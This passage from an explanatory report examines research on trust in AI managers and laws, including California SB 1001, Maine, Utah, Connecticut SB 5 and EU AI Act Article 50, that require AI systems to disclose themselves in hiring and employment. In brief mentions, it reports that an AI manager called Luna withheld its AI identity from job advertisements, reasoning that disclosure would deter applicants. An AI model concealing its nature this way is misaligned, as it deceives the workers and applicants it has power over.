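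These experiments concern trust in people who use AI, so only part of the results apply to AI managers. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), trace the loss of trust to the impressions that using AI is unusual, that the person is not committed to the job, and that the work doesn't reflect their own judgement. A worker could easily think this of a human manager who has ChatGPT write her appraisals. Accusing Luna of laziness for being an AI makes little sense, but workers could accuse Andon Labs of it for leaving their supervision to a program.

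The finding about exposure probably carries over better, because an employer can hide an AI manager much as a designer can hide an AI tool. If workers found out, the employer would lose their trust, and they also rely on its word about pay and safety. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment on public health messages with 1,500 people, found a similar pattern. Disclosing the AI up front made the messages less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information, but they still trusted the institution. When they learned about the AI only afterwards, they trusted the source considerably less.

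### Working under an AI that people know about

In most of the newer experiments on AI managers, researchers tell people the truth about whether their manager is an AI. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 workers made three ten-minute attempts to produce an iron pickaxe in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things. After each attempt, a manager rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. A label on the screen showed whether the manager was a human or an AI.

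Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI that followed rules written by humans paid 18 cents, about 40% less, yet its workers felt just as fairly treated and just as motivated. People who got a lower rating than they had given themselves tended to feel wronged under human managers, but they minded less under this AI. Dong and colleagues warn of "silent exploitation". But workers under another AI, which paid only 11 cents, reported feeling less fairly treated and less motivated.

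Disclosure may not always protect workers. A worker who knows that an AI gave her a low rating may see it as a measurement, when she would have taken the same rating from a human as an insult and argued. The experiment can't confirm this, because every worker managed by an AI knew it, and workers had no way to message their managers or each other. It measured how unfair people felt a rating was, which is only a rough guide to whether they would object.

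Even so, it suggests also telling workers how the AI's ratings compare with those of human managers. Human managers rated people as advanced 46% of the time, and the AI did so 1% of the time. A worker who knows only that her manager is an AI might assume that its ratings are objective. If she also knew these figures, she would have a reason to complain.

Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 employees in Hungary to imagine getting an appraisal from their supervisor. Everyone read the same text, and only the account of how the supervisor had produced it varied. They answered on scales from 1 to 7:

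| How the supervisor produced the appraisal | Would correct the mistake | Would ask the supervisor for help | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote it personally | 6.02 | 5.31 | 4.79 |
| Wrote it, then refined it with AI | 5.56 | 4.82 | 4.68 |
| Reviewed and approved an AI's text | 5.18 | 4.57 | 4.30 |
| Used an AI's text unchanged | 4.43 | 3.43 | 3.66 |

Willingness to ask for help fell the most, and a worker who won't ask her manager a question probably won't dispute a warning either. But these employees may have been annoyed that a human supervisor hadn't bothered to write to them, and a worker whose manager is an AI has no such person to resent. Marót and colleagues also caution that imagined reactions to a prominent label may be stronger than reactions in a real workplace.

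An appraisal that the supervisor wrote and then refined with AI did not score significantly differently from a fully human one. An employer worried about disclosure could therefore keep a human author and say openly that AI helped. This fits poorly with Schilke and Reimann's finding that even proofreading with AI reduces trust, perhaps because employees judge a supervisor's feedback partly by whether the supervisor thought about them at all. HKUST's *AI managers may be efficient. Do workers trust them?* (2025) reports that AI bosses have the advantage in ability and integrity, though people still trust them less than human ones. This similarly suggests that their likely weakness is benevolence, the third basis of trust it lists.

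Workers also seem less willing to follow some orders from an AI. In *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions*, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott ran four experiments with 1,701 people and found that they followed unethical instructions more readily from a human supervisor than from an AI one. If an AI manager tells staff to mislead a customer, it is better that they know the order comes from an AI. But a worker who takes an AI less seriously might also ignore it when it tells her to mop up a spill.

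### Whether secrecy pays

The results from Omega Corp support an argument for not telling workers. Employees who thought a manager had written the AI's feedback learned more and collected more, so telling them seems to hurt both them and the company. Tong and colleagues call the lost performance a "deadweight loss" that benefits nobody, but they don't recommend secrecy. They want employers and governments to accompany disclosure with explanation and retraining.

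Tong and colleagues treat the employees' fear of replacement as a bias, since Omega Corp was using the AI to help its staff. But in a footnote they call the concern valid, noting that a quarter of call-centre operators were considering replacing human agents with AI. A 20-year-old deciding whether to make a career of this work had good reason to want to know that software could find more mistakes in a call than an experienced manager could. Part of the 5.4% loss may have come from employees learning something true and useful.

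Most of the extra money also went to the company. At the exchange rate Tong and colleagues use, each employee collected about $95 more per day when the AI was hidden. They didn't measure what employees earned. The employees gained some skill, which may have helped them get through probation. Borrowers paid more, though perhaps after politer calls, since insulting them was one of the mistakes the feedback pointed out.

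The experiment also didn't test what happens when employees find out. It lasted a month, and company policy forbade employees to share their feedback with colleagues. An AI that phones people and runs their shop for a year is much harder to hide, and Luna's staff knew it was an AI by the time reporters visited.

Suppose a worker produces 6% more while she thinks her AI manager is human, which is the gap between the two groups that got the AI's feedback. She finds out three months into a one-year job. If her output for the remaining nine months is more than 2% below what it would have been with disclosure from the start, the company loses by not telling her, because nine months at 2% cancels three months at 6%. If she finds out after six months, the break-even drop is 6%. Nobody has measured this drop for an AI manager, but the experiments on exposure give an employer reason to expect one.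 The calculation leaves out workers who quit.

An employer can't avoid the problem by asking each worker for permission to hide the AI, because the question would reveal it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people could instead agree to a general policy, comparing this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen. For example, a workforce might agree that any feedback email may be written by either a human or an AI. Everyone would then know that the company uses AI, which was not true at Omega Corp. This could work for advice on telephone scripts, but it suits an AI manager badly because it would hide the party with power, whereas the orchestra's screen protects musicians from the people who have power over them.

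### Whether the dislike fades

If workers get used to an AI manager within a few weeks, the employer loses little by telling them. At Omega Corp, the disclosure effect appeared among employees who had been there for up to three months, but was not statistically distinguishable from zero among those who had been there longer. This difference doesn't show that workers get used to AI managers, because nobody in the experiment had received AI feedback before. Tong and colleagues think the longer-serving employees felt more secure because they knew more people at the company. The groups were also small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

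*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence that experience can change people's minds. In three experiments with 975 people, players exchanged messages with two candidates and chose which one, if either, to trust with some points. Some candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, and these were more generous than the humans. In the first experiment, bots returned about 19 of every 30 points, compared with 11 for humans.

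When the game hid which candidates were bots, players wrongly credited humans with the bots' generosity, so they did not learn that the bots were the better partners or come to prefer them. When the game labelled the bots, players avoided them at first but gradually came to choose them more often than humans.

The players in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' game never made this shift, perhaps because each of them faced a single partner and had nothing to compare it with. Workers who have had human managers can make a comparison. If they know that their current manager is an AI, they may come to prefer it, for example because it shares out weekend shifts more fairly than the last manager did, or they may equally learn that it is worse.

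To find out whether workers' dislike of an AI manager fades, a company with many branches could choose at random which ones get an AI manager first, tell all the staff the truth, and follow them for a year. This would measure the combined effect of the AI and the disclosure. To study disclosure separately without lying, the company could tell everyone at the start and then vary how often the AI's messages remind workers that it is an AI. If frequent reminders lowered performance in the first month but not in the twelfth, the dislike would probably have faded.

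The company would have to count the people who left. If ten of 50 workers hate having an AI boss and all ten quit, the average opinion of the AI improves even though nobody changed their mind. A fall in complaints would be just as hard to interpret, since the Minecraft workers felt fairly treated on about 40% less pay. The researchers would need to compare the AI's ratings and pay decisions with those of human managers to tell whether workers stopped complaining because the AI treated them well.

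## Laws that make bots identify themselves

Several legislatures have passed laws that require an AI to identify itself in conversation, so an employer may not be free to keep its AI secret. Most of these laws were meant to protect customers, voters or users of companion apps, and it is often unclear whether they also protect job applicants.

Suppose Carol applies to be a shop assistant and gets a link to a video call. The interviewer is an AI with its camera off. It asks about her experience for 15 minutes, in a voice that sounds human apart from a slightly odd rhythm. It doesn't tell her it is an AI, and Carol doesn't ask. If she gets the job, the same AI will set her shifts and message her at work.

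### California and the sale of services

California's bot law, SB 1001, took effect on 1 July 2019 and is still in force. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate online with someone in California if whoever uses the bot intends to mislead that person about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. The user's aim must also be either to sway an election or to encourage a "purchase or sale of goods or services in a commercial transaction". The user can avoid liability by disclosing the bot clearly and conspicuously, but the section sets no deadline for doing so. The law firm Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* gives the penalty as up to $2,500 per violation.

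*California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (Akin Gump, 2019) quotes the law's definition of a bot, an automated online account whose actions are all or almost all "not the result of a person". An AI that joins a video call through its own account seems to fit. But "online" means on a public-facing website or application. Anyone can use a video-call service, but Carol's call is private, so the shop could argue that the definition doesn't cover it. An ordinary telephone interview would be even harder to fit.

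The larger question is whether a job offer counts as a purchase or sale of services. Carol could argue that she would be selling the shop her work by the hour. The section covers purchases as well as sales and doesn't mention consumers. The shop could reply that hardly anyone calls taking a job a commercial transaction, and that legislators usually regulate jobs through employment law. Under the federal Clayton Act, human labour is not "a commodity or article of commerce", though that is a rule of competition law, and SB 1001 refers to services. The shop probably has the better argument about employees. Its argument is much weaker for freelancers, because a designer whom an AI hires to draw a logo is selling a service in the ordinary commercial sense.

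Carol would also have to show that the shop meant to deceive her about the content of the conversation. If the AI described the pay and hours correctly, the shop could say she was mistaken only about who was speaking. She could answer that "you'll report to me" means something different when an AI says it. It is also hard to prove intent from silence, unless someone has recorded a reason like Luna's, which was that disclosure would deter good applicants.

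SB 1001 probably doesn't protect Carol, and no court or regulator appears to have applied it to a job interview. The California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025) would have amended SB 1001, but a committee held the bill in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

### Whether an applicant is a consumer

The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a supplier that uses generative AI in connection with a consumer transaction to disclose it if the person asks. The person must make a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. "Why is your camera off?" would probably not be clear enough. Since Carol asked nothing, the AI's silence would be lawful even if she were a consumer.

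Carol's job at the shop almost certainly isn't a consumer transaction under Utah's consumer statute, which defines the term mainly as a transfer of goods or services to someone for personal, family or household purposes. In a job, Carol provides services to the shop. The definition also covers some business opportunities in which a person pays money and then has to do continuing work. So an AI that recruits people into a scheme that requires them to buy a starter kit first might have to answer truthfully if asked whether it is an AI, while one that recruits for an ordinary job would not.

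Utah requires disclosure at the start when people in licensed occupations use AI for high-risk interactions, such as giving medical or legal advice. A job interview at a shop isn't a licensed service, so this rule wouldn't cover it. A supplier that discloses the AI at the start and throughout the conversation is safe from enforcement. Otherwise the state can fine it up to $2,500 per violation, and the supplier can't defend itself by saying the AI made the statement. The law is still in force. Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) explains that a 2025 bill postponed its automatic repeal from May 2025 to July 2027.

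Maine's law applies even if nobody asks whether they are dealing with a bot. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) forbids a business to use a chatbot, or any other computer technology, in trade and commerce with a consumer in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. The business can comply by notifying the consumer clearly and conspicuously, but the section doesn't specify when. Nobody has to prove that the business intended to mislead. If Carol counted as a consumer, using a humanlike voice and going 15 minutes without telling her it was an AI would probably be enough to break the law.

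The section doesn't define "consumer". Maine's Unfair Trade Practices Act defines trade and commerce to include the sale or distribution of any services and any trade "directly or indirectly affecting the people of this State". Under that act, courts must also follow federal interpretations of unfair and deceptive practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has sometimes protected people looking for work. In 2017, Uber paid $20 million to settle the Commission's charges that it had exaggerated earnings to recruit drivers. Carol's lawyer could cite that case, though Uber treated its drivers as independent businesses and the shop would employ Carol.

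But people don't usually call a job applicant a consumer, and the law's supporters seem to have had shoppers in mind. Maine House Democrats' *Committee advances Kuhn bill to protect Maine consumers* describes the bill as a way of "informing customers" that they are communicating with a non-human system. The law is probably better read as not treating applicants as consumers, but no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the question.

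Maine's law has been in force since late September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026). A breach violates the Unfair Trade Practices Act, under which the attorney general can seek an injunction and up to $10,000 for each intentional violation. Only people who bought or leased something for personal use can bring private lawsuits under that act, so Carol probably couldn't sue even if a court thought the shop had misled her.

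In both states, a shopper who asks an AI about a candle therefore has better protection than an employee whose shifts an AI sets. The argument from authority implies that the employee should have the better protection.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems intended to interact directly with "natural persons", meaning human beings. Carol is a natural person whether she is buying a candle or applying for a job, so the question of who is a consumer doesn't arise. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission expects regulators to apply the article, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

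The duty falls on the provider, meaning the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If the shop built the interviewer itself, the shop would be the provider. If it bought a finished product, the vendor would have to design the product to tell people it is an AI. A business that modifies a system and puts it into service under its own name can also become a provider. The Commission gives retraining on new data as an example of a modification. It is less clear whether instructing the AI not to say it is an AI would count. The vendor could argue that the shop had changed how the system works, and the shop could reply that it had only used a setting the vendor left open.

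Carol must be told clearly, no later than the first interaction, that she is dealing with an AI. The European Commission considers a spoken statement at the start of a call suitable, but not a sentence buried in the terms and conditions. Calling the interviewer a "hiring assistant" isn't enough, because a human could have that title. The system must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about this. An AI agent should also say whom it is acting for, which would help a worker who doesn't know which company is behind "Luna".

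These rules would not have required Luna to say in its job advertisement that it was an AI. The Commission counts only two-way exchanges as interactions, and an advertisement is one-way. An emailed invitation should carry a label if the AI sending it can read and answer replies. So Article 50 requires disclosure at first contact but not before someone applies.

Article 50(1) also doesn't apply when a manager properly reviews an AI's draft and sends it as her own message, because the applicant isn't interacting directly with the AI. But a company can't avoid the duty just because a human could have intervened. Approving messages unread would probably not count as proper review.

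Article 50(1) has applied since 2 August 2026, including to systems already in use. The EU postponed some other transparency duties, but those delays don't affect an AI interviewer's duty to disclose that it is an AI. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* gives the new dates as 2 December 2026 for marking the output of existing generative systems and 2 February 2027 for making watermark detectors work together.

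The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the lower amount applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €1 million would face a fine of at most €30,000. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national regulator. No court or regulator appears to have decided a case about an AI interviewer yet, but the rules have applied for only four months.

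The act doesn't cover a shop in San Francisco that interviews Californians. It would probably cover a foreign company that puts its AI recruiter on the EU market, or uses it to interview people there for remote jobs. The act exempts systems put into service solely for scientific research, so a company like Andon Labs, if covered, might argue that its shop is an experiment. But the exemption ends when a company also uses the system for another purpose, such as running a shop that employs people and sells mugs.

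### Whether an odd voice is enough

Article 50(1) doesn't apply if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, in the circumstances, that they are dealing with an AI. The shop would argue that Carol heard an odd rhythm, saw no face and had surely read about AI interviewers, so a careful person would have realised.

Each of these clues could also come from a human. People turn their cameras off because the connection is poor or the kitchen is untidy. An odd rhythm could come from a bad microphone, a second language or a speech-generating device. The European Commission says a robotic voice makes an AI more obvious and a genuinely human-sounding one makes it less obvious. It adds that knowing AI systems exist is different from recognising one, and wants to limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". The shop also has to consider everyone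 likely to apply, including older people and people with disabilities, who may find it harder to tell that the voice is an AI.

On that reading, Carol's interviewer isn't obviously an AI. A flat, mechanical voice might make it obvious if the rest of the call were equally artificial, but an employer would take a risk by relying on that. The reaction of the worker who found Luna's late disclosure jarring is some evidence that a careful applicant can talk to an AI for several minutes without noticing. An employer could test its own system by asking applicants after the call what they thought they had been talking to, but telling them at the start would be simpler.

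The exception may matter more once Carol has the job. One of the Commission's examples of an obvious AI is an internal assistant for trained, AI-literate staff who know they are using AI, for instance in a personnel department. An employer could argue that its staff likewise know Luna is an AI. That argument works only if the employer has already made sure they know.

### Newer laws on agents and callers

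The American law that fits Carol best is Connecticut's SB 5. According to Orrick's tracker, it takes effect on 1 October 2026 and requires businesses that use "automated employment-related decision technology" intended to interact with applicants or employees to tell them they are interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious. The technology's developer can agree by contract to take on this duty. A breach is an unfair or deceptive trade practice.

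If Carol lived in Connecticut, her interviewer's failure to say it was an AI would probably break this law, as long as its questions or scores helped decide whether she got the job. An employer might argue that its AI only records answers for a human to judge, and so isn't decision technology. That would be hard to defend if the AI chose the follow-up questions or wrote the summary. An employer could also make the argument about odd voices, and the Commission's guidance would not apply to narrow the exception. No ruling appears to have settled either point in the law's first two months.

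Iowa's law on conversational AI, in force since July 2026, might also cover an AI interviewer. It applies to developers who offer the public an AI that mainly simulates human conversation, and it requires disclosure if a reasonable person would otherwise think the AI was human. It excludes systems that help a business's customers buy things, but Orrick mentions no exclusion for recruitment. A shop could reply that it invited Carol privately and that its AI's main purpose is hiring. Even if the law applied, Carol's 15-minute interview could have ended before any disclaimer was due, because Orrick says a developer can comply with either a permanent disclaimer or one that appears after every three hours of continuous conversation. The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation or the person's actual damages, if those are greater, with a maximum of $500,000 per developer.

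Other states passed similar laws in 2026 that take effect in 2027, but those in Colorado and Nebraska exclude many systems built for businesses' own use. California's AB 1609, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will bar companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer-service chatbot as human. It protects customers, so a large retailer could have to identify the AI that handles refunds but not the one that interviews applicants for cashier jobs.

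Laws on automated telephone calls don't clearly require an AI that interviews job applicants to identify itself. California's *AB 2905* (2024) covers devices that dial people and play recorded messages. Since January 2025, callers using these devices have had to say if the recorded voice is AI-generated, with a penalty of up to $500 per violation. The law may not cover an AI that listens and replies, because it isn't obviously playing a recording, and is even less likely to cover a video call that the applicant joins through a link. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the federal robocall law, which limits calls made without consent but doesn't require a caller to say that it is AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* describes a bill, H.R. 1027, that would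 require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human. Congress had not passed it when the report came out.

### Misrepresentation and concealment

If no bot law applies, Carol might still sue for fraud. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), the California Supreme Court let a man sue a company that had persuaded him to leave a job in New York and move to Los Angeles. He alleged that it had lied about its finances and his job security. Fraud law therefore covers job offers, and an applicant doesn't have to show that she is a consumer.

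To win a misrepresentation claim in California, Carol would have to prove that the employer made a false statement of fact, knew it was false or had no regard for whether it was true, and meant her to rely on it. She would also have to prove that she reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. If she had asked "Are you a real person?" and the AI had said yes, that answer would have been a false statement. But her interviewer said nothing about itself, so she would probably have to claim concealment.

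An employer is liable for concealment only if it intentionally failed to disclose a material fact that it had a duty to disclose. In *LiMandri v. Judkins* (1997), a California appeal court explained that an employer can owe this duty to a prospective employee when it alone knows the fact, actively hides it, or tells a half-truth. Carol could argue that only the shop knew the voice was an AI, and that "you'll report to me" was a half-truth. The shop would reply that she could have asked. No court appears to have decided whether an employer must tell applicants that their interviewer or manager is an AI.

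Carol would also have to prove what the shop knew and intended. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Orrick explains. That stops the shop from blaming its agent, but it doesn't prove that anyone there meant to deceive Carol. Her case would be stronger if a manager had read the agent's reasons for staying silent and left its instructions unchanged, and weaker if the shop had told the agent to identify itself and it hadn't.

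Even then, Carol may have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. If she didn't get the job, she lost 15 minutes. Suppose she got it, and left a job paying $24 an hour for this one, which paid $22. After six weeks of 40 hours she learns that her manager is an AI and quits, and it takes her four weeks to find work at her old wage. She has lost $480 in lower pay and $3,840 while unemployed, or $4,320 in all. To recover this, she must convince a court that she would have refused the job if she had known. If she stayed for months after finding out, the shop would use that against her.

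California's Labor Code lets people recover double damages if they move for work because of knowingly false statements about matters such as the kind or character of the job. A worker who moved across the state after an AI claimed to be her future human manager might argue that this was a lie about the character of the work. Silence probably wouldn't support a claim, because the code refers to false representations. Rules differ elsewhere. In England, for example, silence before a contract usually isn't misrepresentation, though a half-truth can be.

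### Which laws reach the interview and the job

In the table, Carol is always in the place whose law is being applied, and she never asks whether the interviewer or manager is an AI.

| Law | The interview | Later supervision |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1001 | Probably not, since a job offer is probably not a commercial sale of services | Probably not |
| Utah's disclosure law | No | No |
| Maine's chatbot law | Probably not, unless an applicant counts as a consumer | Probably not |
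| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes, unless the AI is obvious | Yes, if the AI exchanges messages with staff, but not if it only watches them or produces a rota |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | Yes, if the AI helps decide who is hired and isn't obvious | Yes, if the AI interacts with staff, helps make employment decisions and isn't obvious |
| Iowa's conversational AI law | Possibly, but the disclaimer could come too late | Unlikely, since a manager for staff isn't a service to the public |
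| Concealment under California law | Possibly, if Carol proves a duty to tell her, intent, reliance and loss | Possibly, if the silence led her to stay or give something up |

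## Employment laws on notice of automated decisions

An employer can obey most of the laws on AI in hiring without telling applicants that their interviewer is an AI. These laws mainly require notice of automated decisions. A sentence on the careers page, such as "We use automated tools to help assess applicants", meets much of what several of them require. An applicant who reads that and then joins a video call may assume that a person is interviewing her and that a program will score the recording later.

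### Rules for applicants

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. It covers programs whose scores, classifications or recommendations replace or "substantially assist" human judgement about whom to hire or promote. An employer must have an independent auditor check such a tool for racial and sex bias every year, and must publish a summary. At least ten business days beforehand, the employer must tell candidates and employees who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

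An employer can meet the city's notice requirement by posting a notice on its jobs page. Once the notice has been up for ten business days, an AI can interview applicants the same day they apply. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the rules don't require the employer to offer one, so applicants have no right to a human interviewer.

The city also defines "substantially assist" narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence. If a company gives an AI's interview score and a recruiter's opinion of the CV equal weight, the law doesn't apply.

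Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since January 2020, applies when an employer asks applicants for jobs in Illinois to record video interviews and uses AI to analyse the videos. Before the interview, the employer must tell applicants that AI may analyse the video, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it considers, and get their consent. If an applicant refuses, the employer can't use AI to evaluate her, but it doesn't have to consider her in any other way. Her consent, like an employee's, may therefore not be freely given.

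Legislators wrote the act with recorded answers in mind. An employer whose AI interviews people live could argue that nobody submitted a video, and a telephone interview like Luna's involves no video.

Since January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 employees have had to disclose in public job advertisements any use of AI to screen, assess or select applicants. Applicants therefore find out before they spend time applying, whereas Luna chose to leave this information out of its advertisements. But the employer doesn't have to explain what the AI does. "We use AI to screen applicants" could describe a program that searches CVs for keywords, or one that conducts the interview and then runs the shop. The rule also gives applicants no right to a human, and it wouldn't apply to a shop with three employees.

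### Rules that continue after hiring

Illinois went further with HB 3773, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Employers must give notice if they use AI in decisions about recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge or the terms of a job. The notice clause mentions only employees, and Foley's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment* describes it as covering employees. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) treat the law as covering applicants too. The broader reading makes more sense, because notice about AI in recruitment would be of little use if only existing staff received it.

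The law leaves the timing and form of the notice to the state's Department of Human Rights. The department published draft rules in May 2026 but postponed them on 2 June without giving a new timetable, and no final rules appear to have followed. Employers must already notify people but have no official instructions on when or how.

As Seyfarth explains, the draft would have required six items:

1. the system's developer, product name and vendor
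2. the decision it influences
3. its purpose and the categories of data it collects
4. the types of job it is used for
5. a contact for questions
6. the right to request a reasonable accommodation

An employer could list all of these without revealing that the product conducts the interviews. HB 3773 does not give anyone a right to a human decision, but a person who receives no notice can file a civil-rights complaint.

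Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024 but never put it into effect. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

Colorado's 2024 law would have required businesses to tell people when they were interacting with an AI, unless this was obvious. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains no such duty, but it requires employers to notify applicants and employees before using technology that materially influences a decision about their employment. A prominent public notice or a link near the point of interaction is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the employer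 has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it, and to explain how to find out more.

That person can also ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. The law doesn't define "commercially reasonable", so a large employer might say that it rejects too many people to review each case. If a chain rejected 5,000 applicants a month, one in ten asked for a review, and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take 125 hours a month. That is less than one full-time job, so the excuse would be weak for a large company.

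Colorado's law does not cover routine scheduling or workflow management, so an AI that only sets shifts could schedule everyone in a shop without the law requiring notice.

### Two kinds of notice in Connecticut

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (SB 5, 2026) treats identity disclosure and notice of automated decisions as separate duties. Section 9 requires telling people that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Section 10 requires written notice before automated technology helps make a decision. The notice must give the technology's trade name and purpose, the nature of the decision, the data used, where the data comes from, how the data will be assessed, and how to contact the employer.

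Orrick dates the law to 1 October 2026, when these sections formally took effect, but the duties apply only to employers that deploy the technology on or after 1 October 2027. Until then, an employer in Hartford can use an AI interviewer that doesn't disclose it is an AI without breaking this law. The law defines "deploy" as putting a technology into use, so a company that starts using its AI interviewer in September 2027 might argue that it never has to comply. Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* doesn't distinguish between technology deployed before and after October 2027, and tells employers to expect the notice duties from that month.

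Connecticut's definition of an employment decision includes hiring, discipline and discharge but not scheduling or productivity monitoring. The act's sections on employment technology contain no right to an appeal with human review, although Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* describes the act as including one. Only the attorney general can enforce these sections, and can give employers 60 days to fix violations that occur up to the end of 2027.

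### California's veto and its new law

California has two sets of regulations that affect AI in employment. The state's civil-rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated decisions and require employers to keep records for four years. They don't require employers to tell anyone that they use an automated decision system.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules require businesses to notify people before using automated technology to process their personal information for significant decisions, including those about hiring, pay, work assignments, promotion and dismissal. The notice must explain the purpose, how the technology works and what rights the person has. The rules apply mainly to companies that have annual revenue above about $26.6 million or handle personal information on a large scale. Businesses that already use automated technology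 for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

But these privacy rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business doesn't have to give notice under them if a recruiter understands the AI's output, weighs it against other information and has the authority to reject it. Where the rules do apply, people can generally opt out, unless the business lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. In hiring, a business can refuse an opt-out without offering an appeal if it uses the technology only to assess people's ability to do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A dismissed employee therefore has a better chance of reaching a human than a rejected applicant does.

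State senator Jerry McNerney's No Robo Bosses Act (California Legislature, *SB 7*) would have helped applicants more by requiring employers to tell them if an automated system was used in making decisions about the position. Existing workers would also have received written notice. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported. In his veto letter, quoted in Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would cover even "the most innocuous tools", such as basic scheduling software.

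McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947. This bill dropped the advance notice and required notice only after an employer had used a system to discipline or dismiss a worker, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026). Legislators later narrowed it further. They replaced "worker" with "employee", removed references to deactivation (how platforms dismiss gig workers), and deleted a right for workers to sue, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

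Under SB 947, an employer can't rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the output with relevant evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the human can't corroborate the output, the employer can't use it. When the employer announces the decision, it must also tell the employee in a separate written notice that it relied primarily on an automated system, that a human reviewed the decision, and whom to contact. The employee can ask for a description of the data the system used.

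Luna recommended the dismissal at Andon Market about a year before this law applies. If the same thing happened in August 2027, Andon Labs could argue that it hadn't relied primarily on Luna, because Luna first proposed a warning and changed its recommendation after a staff member asked it to reconsider. The law would require Andon Labs to prove this. If it failed, it would owe the employee a notice mentioning an "automated decision system", but the notice wouldn't have to say that this system was Luna, the manager who had been emailing the employee for months.

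### European data protection and the AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and protects both applicants and employees. Under Article 13, a company that collects personal data from someone must tell them at that point who is responsible for the data and why the company wants it. Article 14 covers data from other sources, such as a LinkedIn profile, and generally gives the company up to a month to notify the person. Article 15 lets people ask for their data and related information, and the company normally has a month to answer.

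All three articles require a company to disclose that it makes decisions covered by Article 22, which are decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The company must also give meaningful information about the logic involved and explain the likely consequences. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that people who ask under Article 15 are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

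Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to human intervention, to give their side and to contest the decision. The regulation's introductory text gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision.

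A company can't avoid Article 22 by having someone approve the AI's decisions without considering them. European regulators' guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An AI's interview score might count for the same reason if recruiters nearly always follow it. But if a recruiter listens to the interview and makes up her own mind, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the GDPR's list of information that companies must give applicants doesn't include whether the interviewer was an AI.

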